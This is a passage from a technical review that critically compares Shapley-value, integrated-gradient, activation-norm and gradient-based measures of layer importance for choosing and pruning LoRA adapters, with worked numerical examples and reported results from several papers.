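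*Come Together, But Not Right Now* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Owen's method to estimate Shapley values for the game of reverting updates. The players are the LoRA adapters in a 12-layer image model, one adapter per layer, and the task is classifying textures. Switching an adapter off leaves the pretrained layer in place. After ordinary LoRA training, the adapters in the top four layers received 69% of the credit, compared with 33% in an equal division.

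They then trained adapters with their own method, CoTo, which randomly switches adapters off during the first three-quarters of training, less and less often as training goes on. This spread the credit much more evenly across the layers. Average accuracy on the texture task was 72.0% with ordinary LoRA and 72.7% with CoTo. Since two sets of adapters can do a task about equally well with very different divisions of credit, a high Shapley value in the top layers doesn't prove that the task has to be learned there.

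Zhang and colleagues found that the earliest layers received the most credit, while Zhuang and colleagues found that the last layers did. Both results can be true, because a layer can be essential to the model even if its fine-tuning update contributes little. But they don't establish a general difference between the two Shapley games, since one study used language models and the other used a single vision task.

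### Pruning with Shapley values

Most later work on the removal game aims to make models smaller. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of interaction between layers, measured by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. Layers 27 and 10 were the two least harmful to delete individually, and re-testing after the first deletion selected the same pair. Deleting both gave a perplexity of 15.454, but deleting layers 10 and 11 gave a slightly lower 15.428. The difference is under 0.2%, so the example is better evidence that layers interact than that the interaction matters in practice.

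Ding and colleagues evaluate the model with random sets of layers removed, then train a small neural network to predict performance from the list of remaining layers. They use its predictions to estimate Shapley values, which would otherwise require many more evaluations of the full model. With 12 of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B removed, their method had a perplexity of 38.1 on Wikipedia text, compared with 58.1 for SLEB, a method that deletes layers step by step. With only three layers removed, SLEB was slightly better (14.2 against 14.7). SLEB was also much better on the same text when 12 layers were removed from Llama 3 8B (127 against 305), although Ding and colleagues' method had lower perplexity on two other collections of text. Accounting for many combinations of layers often helps, but the simpler step-by-step search remains competitive.

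*Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the computation by trying every combination of layers only within a window of five neighbouring layers and keeping the rest active. Marini (2026), in *Pruning-aware Shapley values estimation for Large Language Models nonuniform semistructured pruning*, tried to reproduce this method and found that the paper does not give the weights for averaging the combinations. She tested two formulas and found that one worked better for the original method and the other for her extension of it.

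Methods that share the Shapley name can measure quite different things, depending on the formula they use. In a 32-layer model, one formula puts 87.5% of the total weight on removing a layer from an otherwise intact model, which is ordinary ablation. The other puts 87.5% on adding the layer when its four neighbours are all missing. A true Shapley value for the five layers in the window would give each of these cases 20%.

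Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, computed Shapley values for the 144 attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention sub-layers) of a multilingual model fine-tuned on English. A negative value marks a head that lowers accuracy on average, whereas gradient size does not distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones. Removing the heads with clearly negative values raised accuracy on a test of logical inference by an average of 1.6 percentage points over 15 languages, while removing the same number of heads by gradient size left accuracy mostly unchanged.

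As they removed more heads, the Shapley ranking was only 0.6 points better than the gradient ranking on average across all pruning levels, though it was 12 points better with 44% of the heads left. Their estimator removed heads in sampled orders, stopping each order once fewer than half the heads remained. The plain version, which samples complete orders and is closer to the textbook definition of Shapley values, did about one point worse than the gradient ranking.

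### ShapLoRA

Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ShapLoRA*, apply the idea of combinations to the choice of where to put LoRA parameters. Their players are the single slices of an adapter, like those that Suri and colleagues tested. They write each slice as λpqᵀ, where p is a column, qᵀ a row, and λ a number that sets the slice's strength. Setting λ to zero switches the slice off. The procedure for Llama 3 8B has five steps:

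1. Add a rank-16 adapter to each of the seven weight matrices in all 32 blocks, which makes 3,584 slices, and train them on the task until the loss settles.
2. Draw 45 random masks that switch slices off, with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, and add the opposite of each mask, for 90 in total.
3. Under each mask, run validation examples and compute |w · ∂L/∂w| for every LoRA parameter w. A slice's score is its value for λ plus the average values for p and for q.
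4. Average each slice's scores over the 90 masks and discard the lower-scoring half.
5. Start again with new random adapters of the resulting sizes, and train those.

The product w · ∂L/∂w estimates how much the loss would change if w were set to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. When a mask switches a slice off, all the slice's products are zero, because the gradients of p and q are proportional to λ, which is then zero. The opposite mask switches the slice back on, so every slice is active in exactly 45 masks and none scores higher just because it was active more often.

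The resulting score differs considerably from a Shapley value. The masks approximate Owen's random sets, and if the score were the signed product for λ, its average would be a first-order estimate of the Shapley value. But the method never measures the difference in performance with and without a slice, and it takes absolute values. A slice whose estimated effect is +0.3 under one mask and −0.3 under another has an average effect of zero but a score of 0.3, and a consistently harmful slice can score as high as a helpful one. The scores also no longer add up to the model's improvement, which violates the efficiency property. "Gradient sensitivity averaged over random contexts" would be a more exact description, and the paper describes its method only as inspired by Shapley values.

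The random masks seem to help a little. With 90 masks, ShapLoRA scored 82.8% on BoolQ, a set of yes–no questions, 84.5% on PIQA, which tests physical common sense, and 58.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The same sensitivity score without masks gave 81.8%, 83.6% and 57.9%. With 18 masks, most of the gain disappeared, and two of the three results were worse than without masks. Using 900 masks added almost nothing. The paper reports medians of five runs but not their spread, so gains of about one point are only suggestive. The importance scores were stable, with Spearman correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between different random sets of masks.

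### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to divide a prediction among the inputs to a network. The same calculation can divide the benefit of fine-tuning among layers. Multiply all the updates by a common strength t, and raise t from 0, the pretrained model, to 1, the fine-tuned one. Layer l's share of the reduction in loss is

IGₗ = −∫₀¹ gₗ(t) · Δₗ dt,

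where gₗ(t) is the gradient with respect to the layer's weights in the model θ₀ + tΔ. At each t, the sum of −gₗ(t) · Δₗ over the layers is the rate at which the loss is falling, so the shares add up to the total reduction, L(θ₀) − L(θ₀ + Δ). They therefore satisfy the same efficiency condition as Shapley values.

In the earlier two-layer example, layer 1 has an update of 0.1 and a gradient that goes from −1 at the start of the path to 0 at the end. The average gradient is −0.5, so the layer's share is 0.05, which is exactly the amount by which training it reduces the loss. Using only the gradient at the start would give 0.1, and using only the gradient at the end would give zero. The basic advantage of this method over a gradient norm is that it uses the slope along the whole path, not just at one point, and includes the size and direction of the update.

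Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same result when the loss is quadratic. Each layer then receives the effect of its own update plus half of its interaction with each other layer. The two are similar because Owen's method computes Shapley values by averaging over a path from no updates to all updates, as integrated gradients do. Halfway along the path, integrated gradients use a model with every update at half strength, while Owen's method uses models with a random selection of the updates at full strength, half of them on average. When the loss is far from quadratic, these models can behave differently, and integrated gradients don't measure the effect of having one update present and its substitute absent.

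### What the estimates cost

Held and Yang estimate that computing gradient scores for their 144 heads takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, while computing Shapley values takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁶, or 98 times as many. The Shapley calculation took several days on one graphics processor, even with small validation sets.

With a window of five layers, *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* evaluates LLaMA-7B on 512 subsets of layers, while the exact calculation needs 4,294,967,296. This sampling makes Shapley estimates possible for large models, but 512 forward passes would still take roughly 170 times as much arithmetic as a gradient measurement on the same examples, which takes about as much as three forward passes. Integrated gradients fall in between, since 20 points along the path require 20 forward and backward passes, which score all the layers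 at once.

### Can Shapley values serve as the ground truth?

Shapley values account for interactions and satisfy the four axioms, which is a reason to use them as the standard for judging measures that require less computation. One objection is that most subsets of layers produce a model unlike any that existed in training. A network with half its layers bypassed may output nonsense, and measuring how one more layer changes that output reveals little about the layer's role in the working model. Zhao, Derakhshan and colleagues (2025) argue in *IMPQ* that removing whole layers damages performance so severely that the estimates become unreliable and vary widely between samples.

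A less disruptive alternative to removing a layer is to store its weights with 2 bits each instead of 4. One method estimates Shapley values this way and uses them to decide which layers need the higher precision. For Qwen3-8B at an average of 2.5 to 3 bits, this gave a perplexity of 82.7, compared with 101.6 when layers were chosen by activation size. The method also models interactions between pairs of layers, so the improvement can't be credited to Shapley values alone. Reverting a layer's fine-tuning updates is also less disruptive than removing the layer, since every pretrained layer stays in place. The objection to removing components applies least to adapters trained with CoTo, which have already had to work in random subsets.

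But each remedy changes the baseline, the state that counts as absent, and so changes what the Shapley values measure. Marini compared Shapley values that treat an absent layer as bypassed with values that treat it as pruned, with two of every four neighbouring weights set to zero. The pruning-based values consistently gave a better order for pruning layers in this way. It makes sense to choose the baseline that matches the decision, so a model has no single set of Shapley values against which to check every proxy.

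The scale of the value function also affects the ranking. Suppose a different scoring system gives 15 instead of 10 to the best combinations in the three-layer example and leaves the other scores unchanged. All the combinations keep their order, but A and B now receive 4.5 each and C receives 6, so C moves from last to first. This kind of rescaling doesn't change an ablation ranking, which depends only on the order of the scores that remain when each layer is removed. Held and Yang use accuracy, IMPQ uses the average loss per token, and Marini uses the inverse of perplexity. The last two are rescalings of each other, so they could rank the same layers differently even on identical data.

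Sampling noise is the easiest problem to handle, since more samples reduce it and researchers can report the remaining uncertainty. Held and Yang, for instance, bound the error in each head's estimated value and remove a head only if the whole range around that estimate is below zero. Stable estimates can still be biased if the sampling leaves out combinations that matter.

A more basic difficulty is that redundant layers split the credit for a shared contribution. Suppose that five interchangeable layers contribute 6 in total, whether one or all of them are present, and that a sixth layer independently contributes 2. Each of the five receives 1.2, so the sixth ranks first, although the group contributes three times as much. This is arguably a fair division of credit, and a researcher can find the group's value by treating the five layers as one player, but must know which layers belong together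 before calculating the values.

Both games are also limited as guides to placing adapters, because they measure subsets of a model that has already been trained. The benefit of adapting only some layers depends on what those layers learn when they train without the others. ShapLoRA partly addresses this by retraining after it selects the slices, but it still selects them using scores from the first round of training.

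## Activation magnitude: what it measures and where it fails

Two papers that rank layers by "activation norm" may have measured different vectors. At least five go by the name:

| Vector | Norm | Model needed |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after block l | ‖hₗ‖ | Pretrained |
| Output of block l, or of one of its sub-layers | ‖fₗ(hₗ₋₁)‖ | Pretrained |
| Input to a weight matrix | ‖x‖ | Pretrained |
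| Output of the adapter | ‖sBAx‖ | Fine-tuned, at least briefly |
| Change in activations | ‖hₗ(fine-tuned) − hₗ(base)‖ | Both |

Researchers usually measure the norms of the residual stream, block output and matrix input on the pretrained model. These norms depend on the task only through the sample texts and don't reflect any effect of fine-tuning. Only the adapter output and the change in activations can be used to measure that effect, because they exist only after some fine-tuning.

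Pruning methods also use the matrix-input norm. *LoRAP* (2024) credits Wanda, a pruning method from 2023, as the first to score weights by their activations. Wanda's score for the weight Wᵢⱼ is |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖, where Xⱼ lists the values of input j over all the sample tokens. Setting the weight to zero changes output i of the matrix by exactly this amount. *PRILoRA* (2024) decides which entries of the LoRA matrix A to prune during fine-tuning by multiplying them by a running average of the input norms. Such a product is easiest to justify for comparing weights in the same matrix, because their outputs feed into the same later computation, whereas scores from different layers have no common scale.

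In *LoRA-drop*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024) use the adapter's output to measure a layer's importance. This output is zero before training, so they first train all the adapters briefly on 10% of the data. They then calculate each layer's share of the total squared output. The layers with the largest shares, which together make up 90% of the total, keep their own adapters. The others share a single adapter, and training continues.

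Two tests of the score used RoBERTa-base, an older 12-layer model, and GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The first trained ordinary LoRA adapters and then kept only about half of them. In a single run, keeping the adapters with the largest outputs gave an average GLUE score of 76.9, compared with 53.8 for those with the smallest outputs and 86.0 for all of them. The second test used the score to decide which layers should have their own adapters during training. This gave 86.5, compared with 85.6 for a random choice and 85.5 for the reverse ranking. The size of an adapter's output is therefore a good guide to which trained updates a model relies on, but a much weaker guide to where to train them. In the second test, the remaining layers shared an adapter, which probably also narrowed the gap.

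Comparing the norms of activations before and after fine-tuning can miss changes in their direction. *PLoP* (2025) reports that the feature norms of some modules rise substantially during fine-tuning while those of others stay roughly constant. But a vector that turns from (3, 4) to (4, 3) keeps its length of 5, although the difference between the two vectors has length of about 1.4. Changes in the residual stream also carry over to higher layers, so a layer with no adapter can show a large change that comes entirely from the layers below it.

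### From large inputs to important layers

An engineer choosing where to place adapters before fine-tuning can use only the pretrained model's activation norms. The argument for using them is that a weight matrix's gradient grows with the size of its input, layers with larger gradients receive larger updates, and layers with larger updates matter more for the task.

*Activation-Guided Layer Selection for LoRA* (Dawadikar, Shyamsundar and colleagues, 2026) bases the first step of its argument on the single-token gradients of the LoRA matrices A and B, which both scale with the input x. Making x ten times longer makes both gradients ten times larger if the backward signal δ stays the same. The adapter's output also has an upper bound that grows with the input, ‖BAx‖ ≤ ‖BA‖₂ · ‖x‖. Both results are correct, but they compare two inputs to the same layer. Different layers generally have different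 backward signals, so a layer with smaller inputs can have the larger gradient.

In a Pre-LN model such as Llama, normalisation also gives the inputs to the query and value matrices similar lengths in every layer, apart from the learned scale. A longer stream may even weaken the gradients. The derivative of RMSNorm contains a factor of 1/RMS(h), which gives the following limit, as McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, explain:

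gradient norm at the input ≤ (largest entry of the learned scale) × (gradient norm at the output) / RMS(h).

They tested this by setting large coordinates of the stream to zero one at a time. The product of the gradient norm and the stream's RMS stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. The test covers a narrow range, since removing even the largest coordinate changed the RMS by only about 5%. But it supports the prediction that, other things being equal, a block gets a smaller gradient when it writes to a stream with a larger RMS.

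How a gradient changes the weights depends on the optimiser. Dawadikar and colleagues train with AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so a gradient ten times larger throughout training produces updates of about the same size.

Even with plain gradient descent, a larger activation can lead to a smaller total weight update if training runs for long enough. Take a single weight w, starting at zero, with output wx and loss ½(wx − 1)². If x = 1, the initial gradient is −1 and the best weight is 1. If x = 10, the initial gradient is −10 and the best weight is 0.1. The larger input makes the initial gradient ten times larger and the total update ten times smaller, because the gradient grows in proportion to x but the curvature grows in proportion to x². Training reduces the loss by 0.5 in both cases.

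Abbes and colleagues find that activation norm correlates with update size in transformers, so the second step may describe the final ranking even though the algebra doesn't explain it. The last step still doesn't follow, because adapters worked less well in the layers with the largest updates in their Llama-3.1-8B experiments.

### Act-LoRA

Dawadikar and colleagues turn the argument into a selection method called Act-LoRA:

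1. Run batches of task data through the frozen model, 200 for DeBERTaV3-Base and 10 for Llama-3.1-8B.
2. In each layer, record the output of the attention sub-layer before it joins the residual stream, and average its length over tokens and batches.
3. Rescale the averages to run from 0 to 1, which doesn't affect their order.
4. Put rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of the k highest-scoring layers, and train them for three epochs.

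The theory's algebra concerns the input x to the query and value matrices, while the rule measures the output of attention, which also depends on the value and output matrices and on how attention combines the tokens. A layer can therefore have a large attention output without having large inputs.

Dawadikar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and DeBERTaV3-Base (184 million parameters) on the nine GLUE tasks with three random seeds. Changes in the table are relative to LoRA on every layer, and the last column is the plain average of the paper's reported task scores.

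| Model | Layers adapted | LoRA parameters | GPU hours | Reported change in GLUE score | Average of task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3-Base | 12 | | | | 80.4 |
| | 6 | −50% | −21.7% | −1.1% | 78.8 |
| | 2 | −83% | −40.0% | −3.6% | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | | | | 77.6 |
| | 24 | −25% | −2.1% | −0.13% | 77.3 |
| | 16 | −50% | −7.7% | −3.2% | 74.8 |

The paper's main claims are that the method saves 20% of GPU hours for a 1% lower score on DeBERTaV3-Base, and 2% of GPU hours for a drop of under 0.15% on Llama-3.1-8B. The individual task scores suggest somewhat larger losses, of about 2% and 0.4%. The losses also varied by dataset. With six layers adapted, DeBERTaV3-Base lost only 0.2 points on MNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but 7.8 on MRPC, a small dataset of paraphrases. Dawadikar and colleagues therefore recommend the method for medium-sized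 and large datasets.

The experiments compare selecting layers by activation norm with LoRA on every layer, with AdaLoRA (which adjusts the rank of each adapter during training), and, on one task, with full fine-tuning and several other methods that train few parameters. They show that half of the adapters are often nearly enough, but that could be true of many different halves. Judging the ranking itself would require comparing it with other ways of choosing the same number of layers, such as a random choice, the last k layers, or the k layers with the lowest activation norms, and the experiments include none of these.

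The time savings are also weak evidence for the ranking, because they come mostly from having fewer adapters. On BERT-Base, another older 12-layer model, the time per training step rose from 33.7 milliseconds with two adapted layers to 51.2 with all 12. Accuracy was practically the same with any number of layers from four to 12, so the task may not be demanding enough to reveal a poor choice of layers.

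### Stability and validity

Dawadikar and colleagues also present activation norms as more reproducible than gradient norms. They ranked the layers with ten random seeds on SST-2, the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the proportion of layer pairs that are in the same order in two rankings, minus the proportion in opposite orders.

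| Model | Activation norm | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3-Base | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.64 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, rankings from two seeds agreed on the order of about 96% of layer pairs by activation norm and 82% by gradient norm. Both measures gave the same top 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers with every seed, so most of the disagreement between the gradient rankings was further down. It could still affect a choice of 16 or 24 layers, the numbers used in the Llama experiments.

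A score can be stable, giving the same result each time, without measuring what its user wants to know. Numbering the layers from 1 to 32 would give a perfect τ of 1 but contain no information about the task. Activation norms are stable for a similar reason. They are averages over many tokens in a model whose weights are the same for every seed, so only the sample of text can change the result.

The activation norms were also nearly the same for every GLUE task. Dawadikar and colleagues conclude that the norms mainly reflect the structure of the pretrained model and are independent of the task. An engineer could therefore measure them once and reuse them, but they can identify the important layers for each task only if those layers are always the same. Zhou and colleagues found that the distribution of the adapter's output across layers, by contrast, varied by task.

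Dawadikar and colleagues tested importance scores directly, though only on one model and task. After fine-tuning DeBERTaV3-Base on SST-2, they set the query and value matrices to zero in individual layers and treated the fall in accuracy as the true importance. For the query matrices, activation norm had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with this measure, compared with 0.32 for the next best score, which combines weights and gradients. The correlation between random rankings of 12 layers has a standard deviation of about 0.30, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

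Setting a whole matrix to zero also tests necessity, not placement benefit. The correlation may not hold generally, since Abbes and colleagues find a negative correlation between activation norm and necessity when they bypass whole layers in other transformers.

### Growth of the residual stream

The length of the residual stream usually increases with depth in Pre-LN models, which *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes as well known. Expanding the squared length shows why:

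‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·f + ‖f‖².

The stream gets longer unless the block's output f points far enough against it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that growth with depth can be roughly linear early in training, when the outputs point in about the same direction as the original token vector. Suppose the token vector and the outputs of 32 blocks all have length 1. The final stream has length 33 if they all point the same way, and about 5.7 if they are all at right angles to each other. In both cases, ‖hₗ‖ ranks the last layer highest, even though every block added a vector of the same length.

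The last block may have the least influence. According to *SiameseNorm* (2026), the residual stream in a Pre-LN model grows longer with depth, which dilutes the contribution of deeper blocks. Normalisation removes the stream's length, so later blocks respond to its direction. An output of length 1 at right angles to the stream turns it by 45 degrees if the stream has length 1, but by less than 2 degrees if it has length 32.

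The same problem affects block-output norms. An output of length 10 added at right angles to a residual stream of length 100 turns the stream by about 6 degrees, while an output of length 5 added at right angles to a stream of length 10 turns it by about 27 degrees. Dividing the output's norm by the stream's norm corrects for this, but the ratio still doesn't show whether the change in direction helps with the task.

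Model designers can change how activation magnitude grows with depth for reasons unrelated to any fine-tuning task. LayerNorm Scaling, a method described in *LayerRoPE*, multiplies the normalised input of block l by 1/√(l + 1), which is 0.5 for block 3 and 0.18 for block 31. In a model that uses it, ranking layers by matrix-input norm would tend to favour the early ones simply because of this scaling.

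### Massive activations

A few coordinates of the residual stream can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. McClendon and colleagues, following Sun and colleagues (2024), call an activation massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median for its layer. Massive activations usually occur in the same few coordinates, at the first token or at delimiters such as punctuation, and hardly change with the input.

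One such coordinate can dominate a norm. A vector of 4,096 entries, all of size 1, has length 64. Changing one entry to 1,000 increases the length to 1,002. How much this affects a layer's score depends on how the researcher combines the lengths across tokens. In a text of 128 tokens where only the first token has the large entry, the average length rises from 64 to about 71. If the researcher adds up squared lengths instead, the first token accounts for about two-thirds of the total.

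The matrix-input norm does not reflect the massive activation because the input is normalised first. In this example, RMSNorm with a learned scale of one reduces the entry of 1,000 to about 64 and the others from 1 to 0.06, which brings the vector's length back to 64. The massive activation therefore sharply raises the residual-stream norm at the first token but leaves the matrix-input norm there unchanged. Because blocks add to the stream, a massive coordinate written by an early block raises ‖hₗ‖ in every later layer until some block removes it.

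These coordinates act as a constant bias in attention, and removing them can damage the model. This suggests they are necessary to the pretrained model in general, but it doesn't connect them with a particular fine-tuning task. McClendon and colleagues found that the three largest coordinates in one model stayed the same across ten unrelated passages of text, which is another stable measurement that contains little information about the task.

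The location and size of massive activations also depend on details of pretraining. Three versions of Pythia-410m, a small language model, were trained on the same data with different random seeds and shared none of their three largest coordinates. In other experiments, the peak size of a massive activation was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. Quadrupling the weight decay would roughly halve the peak.

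### Large outputs with no effect on the loss

A block can also produce a large output that makes no difference to the prediction. Abbes and colleagues derive an approximation for the effect of bypassing block l. Its size is

|G · (Mₗ fₗ)|,

where fₗ is the block's output, G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the final residual stream, and Mₗ is a matrix that describes how the later blocks transform a small change in the stream. They point out that the later blocks can amplify, suppress, rotate or cancel the change. The effect is zero if Mₗfₗ is zero or at right angles to G, however long fₗ is.

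For example, suppose the stream has three coordinates and starts at (1, 0, 0). Two blocks add their outputs to give a final vector (a, b, c), and the loss is ½(a − 3)², which depends only on the first coordinate.

| Block | Output | Activation norm | Loss with both blocks | Loss without this block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 30, 40) | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Block 1's output is 50 times longer than block 2's, but removing block 1 has no effect because its output is at right angles to the gradient G = (−1, 0, 0). An adapter that changed only the second and third coordinates of this output would also have no effect, even if its own output norm were large.

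The example leaves out the normalisation before the prediction. With normalisation, the large second and third coordinates would shrink the first one, so block 1 would affect the loss indirectly. A third block with output (0, −b, −c) would remove this effect, because the final vector would be (2, 0, 0) whether or not block 1 is present. Blocks 1 and 3 would then both have activation norms of 50, but their outputs would cancel exactly.

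Measuring the effect on the model's output avoids this problem. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) does so for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer model with rank-8 adapters on the query, key and value matrices. For each component c and input text, it records

|p(with all of LoRA) − p(with c ablated)|,

where p is the probability of the token that the full LoRA model considers most likely, and then averages over a set of texts. In the three-block example, block 1 would score zero by this measure. Like the ShapLoRA score, this one doesn't distinguish harmful components from helpful ones, and the most likely token isn't always the correct one.

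## Gradient magnitude: what it measures and where it fails

Unlike an activation norm, which describes what a layer already does, a gradient norm describes what changing the layer could do. In the earlier example with two blocks, block 1 wrote only to coordinates that don't affect the loss, and block 2 wrote to the one that does. The backward signal is (−1, 0, 0) at the output of both blocks, because raising the first coordinate would lower the loss whichever block did it. For a single token, the gradient norm is the norm of this signal times the norm of the matrix's input. The two blocks therefore have equal gradient norms if their inputs have equal norms, even though removing block 1 has no effect.

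A large gradient is therefore weak evidence that a layer is necessary. The case for using gradients to estimate placement benefit is stronger, because both depend on what happens when the weights change.

### What a raw gradient gets right

For very small changes to the weights, the gradient is exact. If plain gradient descent takes one step with learning rate η, the loss falls by about

η(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² + … + ‖gₙ‖²),

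where gₗ is the gradient with respect to the weights of layer l. The error is proportional to η², so each layer's share of an infinitesimal step is exactly its squared gradient norm. Interactions between layers don't appear in this formula, because they are second-order effects.

Under AdamW, the ranking depends on a different norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. AdamW's first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about η, whatever the gradient's size, so the loss falls by about η times that sum. Updating a layer with gradient (3, 0, 0, 0) lowers the loss by 9η under plain gradient descent and 3η under AdamW. Updating a layer with gradient (1, 1, 1, 1) lowers it by 4η under both, so the two optimisers rank these layers in opposite orders.

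Unlike the pretrained model's activation norms, gradients also depend on the task's labels. Swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" on the same film reviews changes the gradients but not the activations. Measuring gradients takes little time and memory. For GPT-2 models, Xu and colleagues report 1.35 seconds and 4.1 gigabytes of memory for their gradient-based diagnostic, compared with about 20,000 seconds and 29 gigabytes for LoRA fine-tuning.

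### Four scores from the same derivative

Researchers turn gradients into importance scores in at least four ways:

| Score | Calculation | What it estimates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient norm | ‖g‖ | How fast the loss falls per unit of movement in the steepest direction | First order; exact for infinitesimal steps |
| Weight times gradient | Absolute value of w · ∂L/∂w | Change in loss if the weight w becomes zero | First order; the error grows with w² |
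| Squared gradient | Average of (∂L/∂w)² over examples | Curvature of the loss for each weight | A second-order quantity, correct only under special conditions |
| Path-averaged gradient | Change in w times the average of ∂L/∂w along a path | The weight's share of the change in loss between two models | Exact in total, if the signs are kept |

The weight-times-gradient score approximates the effect of setting weights to zero, so the kind of importance it estimates depends on which weights are used. For an adapter's weights, it approximates update contribution, because zeroing them restores the pretrained layer. It approximates a form of necessity when applied to pretrained weights, because zeroing those removes part of the layer.

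*AdaLoRA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies the score to adapters. It represents each adapter as a sum of slices λpqᵀ, the form ShapLoRA later used, and starts with about 1.5 times as many slices as it will finally keep. For each batch, it computes I = |w · ∂L/∂w| for every adapter weight w. Since I is noisy, AdaLoRA tracks a moving average of it, Ī, and a moving average of its fluctuations, Ū. A weight's score is Ī · Ū, and AdaLoRA combines weight scores into slice scores in the same way as ShapLoRA. It repeatedly sets λ to zero in the lowest-scoring slices but keeps p and q, so a slice can come back later.

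Their own tests give mixed evidence on whether the gradient improves the score. Compared with the full score, I without smoothing lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points across three adapter sizes. Ranking slices by the size of λ, which uses no gradient, lowered it by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. On RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the unsmoothed score did as well as the full one, while ranking by the size of λ lowered accuracy by up to 1.5 points.

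Chen and Garner, in *A Bayesian Interpretation of Adaptive Low-Rank Adaptation*, separated the two factors of the importance score more directly. They trained AdaLoRA with IVON, an optimiser that estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each weight. In IVON, 1/σ is roughly proportional to the typical size of the weight's gradient, so |μ|/σ resembles weight times gradient. At a target rank of 2, the average GLUE result was 89.18 with |μ| alone, 88.95 with 1/σ alone, 89.23 with |μ|/σ and 88.97 with AdaLoRA's usual importance score. They conclude that the size of the weights is the main indicator of importance. The differences are small, but they give little reason to think that the gradient is what makes the importance score effective.

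*GoRA* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures the importance of each pretrained weight matrix W by weight times gradient. Before training, it averages the gradient of W over several batches to get G, then averages |Wᵢⱼ · Gᵢⱼ| over the matrix's entries. More important matrices receive adapters of higher rank. He, Ye and colleagues also considered the sum of the singular values of G, but found that it reflected importance poorly. With Llama-3.1-8B, GoRA scored 5.1 points higher than LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ranking may not account for the whole gain, because GoRA also uses G to choose the starting values of the adapter matrix B, so that the adapter begins with an approximate gradient step.

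The average squared gradients form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which equals the expected curvature of the loss if the labels are drawn from the model's own predictions. Fine-tuning uses real labels, so the averages can differ considerably from the curvature on a task the model hasn't learned. *FIM-LoRA* (Sathyavageeswaran, 2026) averages squared gradients over eight batches and gives higher ranks to matrices with higher averages. It uses only the gradients of LoRA's B matrices, since those of the A matrices start at zero.

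*FIM-LoRA* calls this score "gradient variance", but the formula doesn't subtract the mean. The average of the squares is the square of the average plus the variance, so the score is high if the batches agree on a large change or if they disagree strongly. Only agreement predicts an improvement. For a single weight with curvature h, training reduces a quadratic loss by ½(average gradient)²/h. If the average squared gradient is a good estimate of h, the reduction becomes

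½ × (average gradient)² / (average squared gradient),

which depends on how consistent the gradients are and not on how large they are.

### Saturation

A gradient is small wherever the loss is locally flat, even if a larger change to the weight would change the loss a lot. Suppose the loss is 1 − w when w is below 1, and 0 otherwise. At w = 2 the slope is zero, so weight times gradient gives a score of zero, but setting w to zero raises the loss from 0 to 1. Averaging the slope along the path from 0 to 2 gives −0.5, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives −1, which is the loss at w = 2 minus the loss at w = 0.

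*IGU-LoRA* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses saturation as one of its main arguments against AdaLoRA's score. It attributes saturation to activation functions such as ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input and so has zero slope there. The argument doesn't transfer directly to the models the paper tests, since the Llama and Qwen families use a smooth function that isn't exactly flat over any range of inputs. But any model trained on log-probabilities has another source of saturation. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This gradient shrinks in magnitude from −0.5 to −0.01 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Once fine-tuning has succeeded, gradients are therefore small in every layer, including the layers whose updates made it succeed.

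### Cancellation between examples

GoRA (He et al.) averages gradients over examples before taking absolute values, so opposite gradients cancel in its score. This cancellation can be correct. Suppose one example has the loss ½(w − 1)² and another has ½(w + 1)². At w = 0 their gradients are −1 and +1, and the average loss is at its minimum, so training this weight would not help. Averaging the gradient norms instead would still give the weight a score of 1.

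If two single-token examples have opposite backward signals δ₁ and δ₂, their gradients for a whole matrix, δ₁x₁ᵀ and δ₂x₂ᵀ, can cancel completely only if the inputs x₁ and x₂ also lie along the same line. If the inputs are at right angles, the matrix can learn a different response to each. Complete cancellation therefore shows that the layer can't yet tell the examples apart. The score becomes misleading if training changes earlier layers so that the inputs separate, because the layer can then learn something that its initial gradient didn't reflect.

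### Reading the gradient before training

A gradient at the pretrained weights describes only the start of training. Shi and colleagues' results give some reason for caution about relying on such an early measurement, since the matrices their learned masks selected after 1% of training overlapped with the final selection only slightly more than randomly chosen ones would.

Gradient profiles can be much more stable than this. In *When Gradient Importance Lies*, Sawant (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on GSM8K with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and rewards the better ones. With the same adapter rank in every layer, the distribution of gradient norms across layers in the first 250 steps correlated at 0.96 with the distribution in the last 250.

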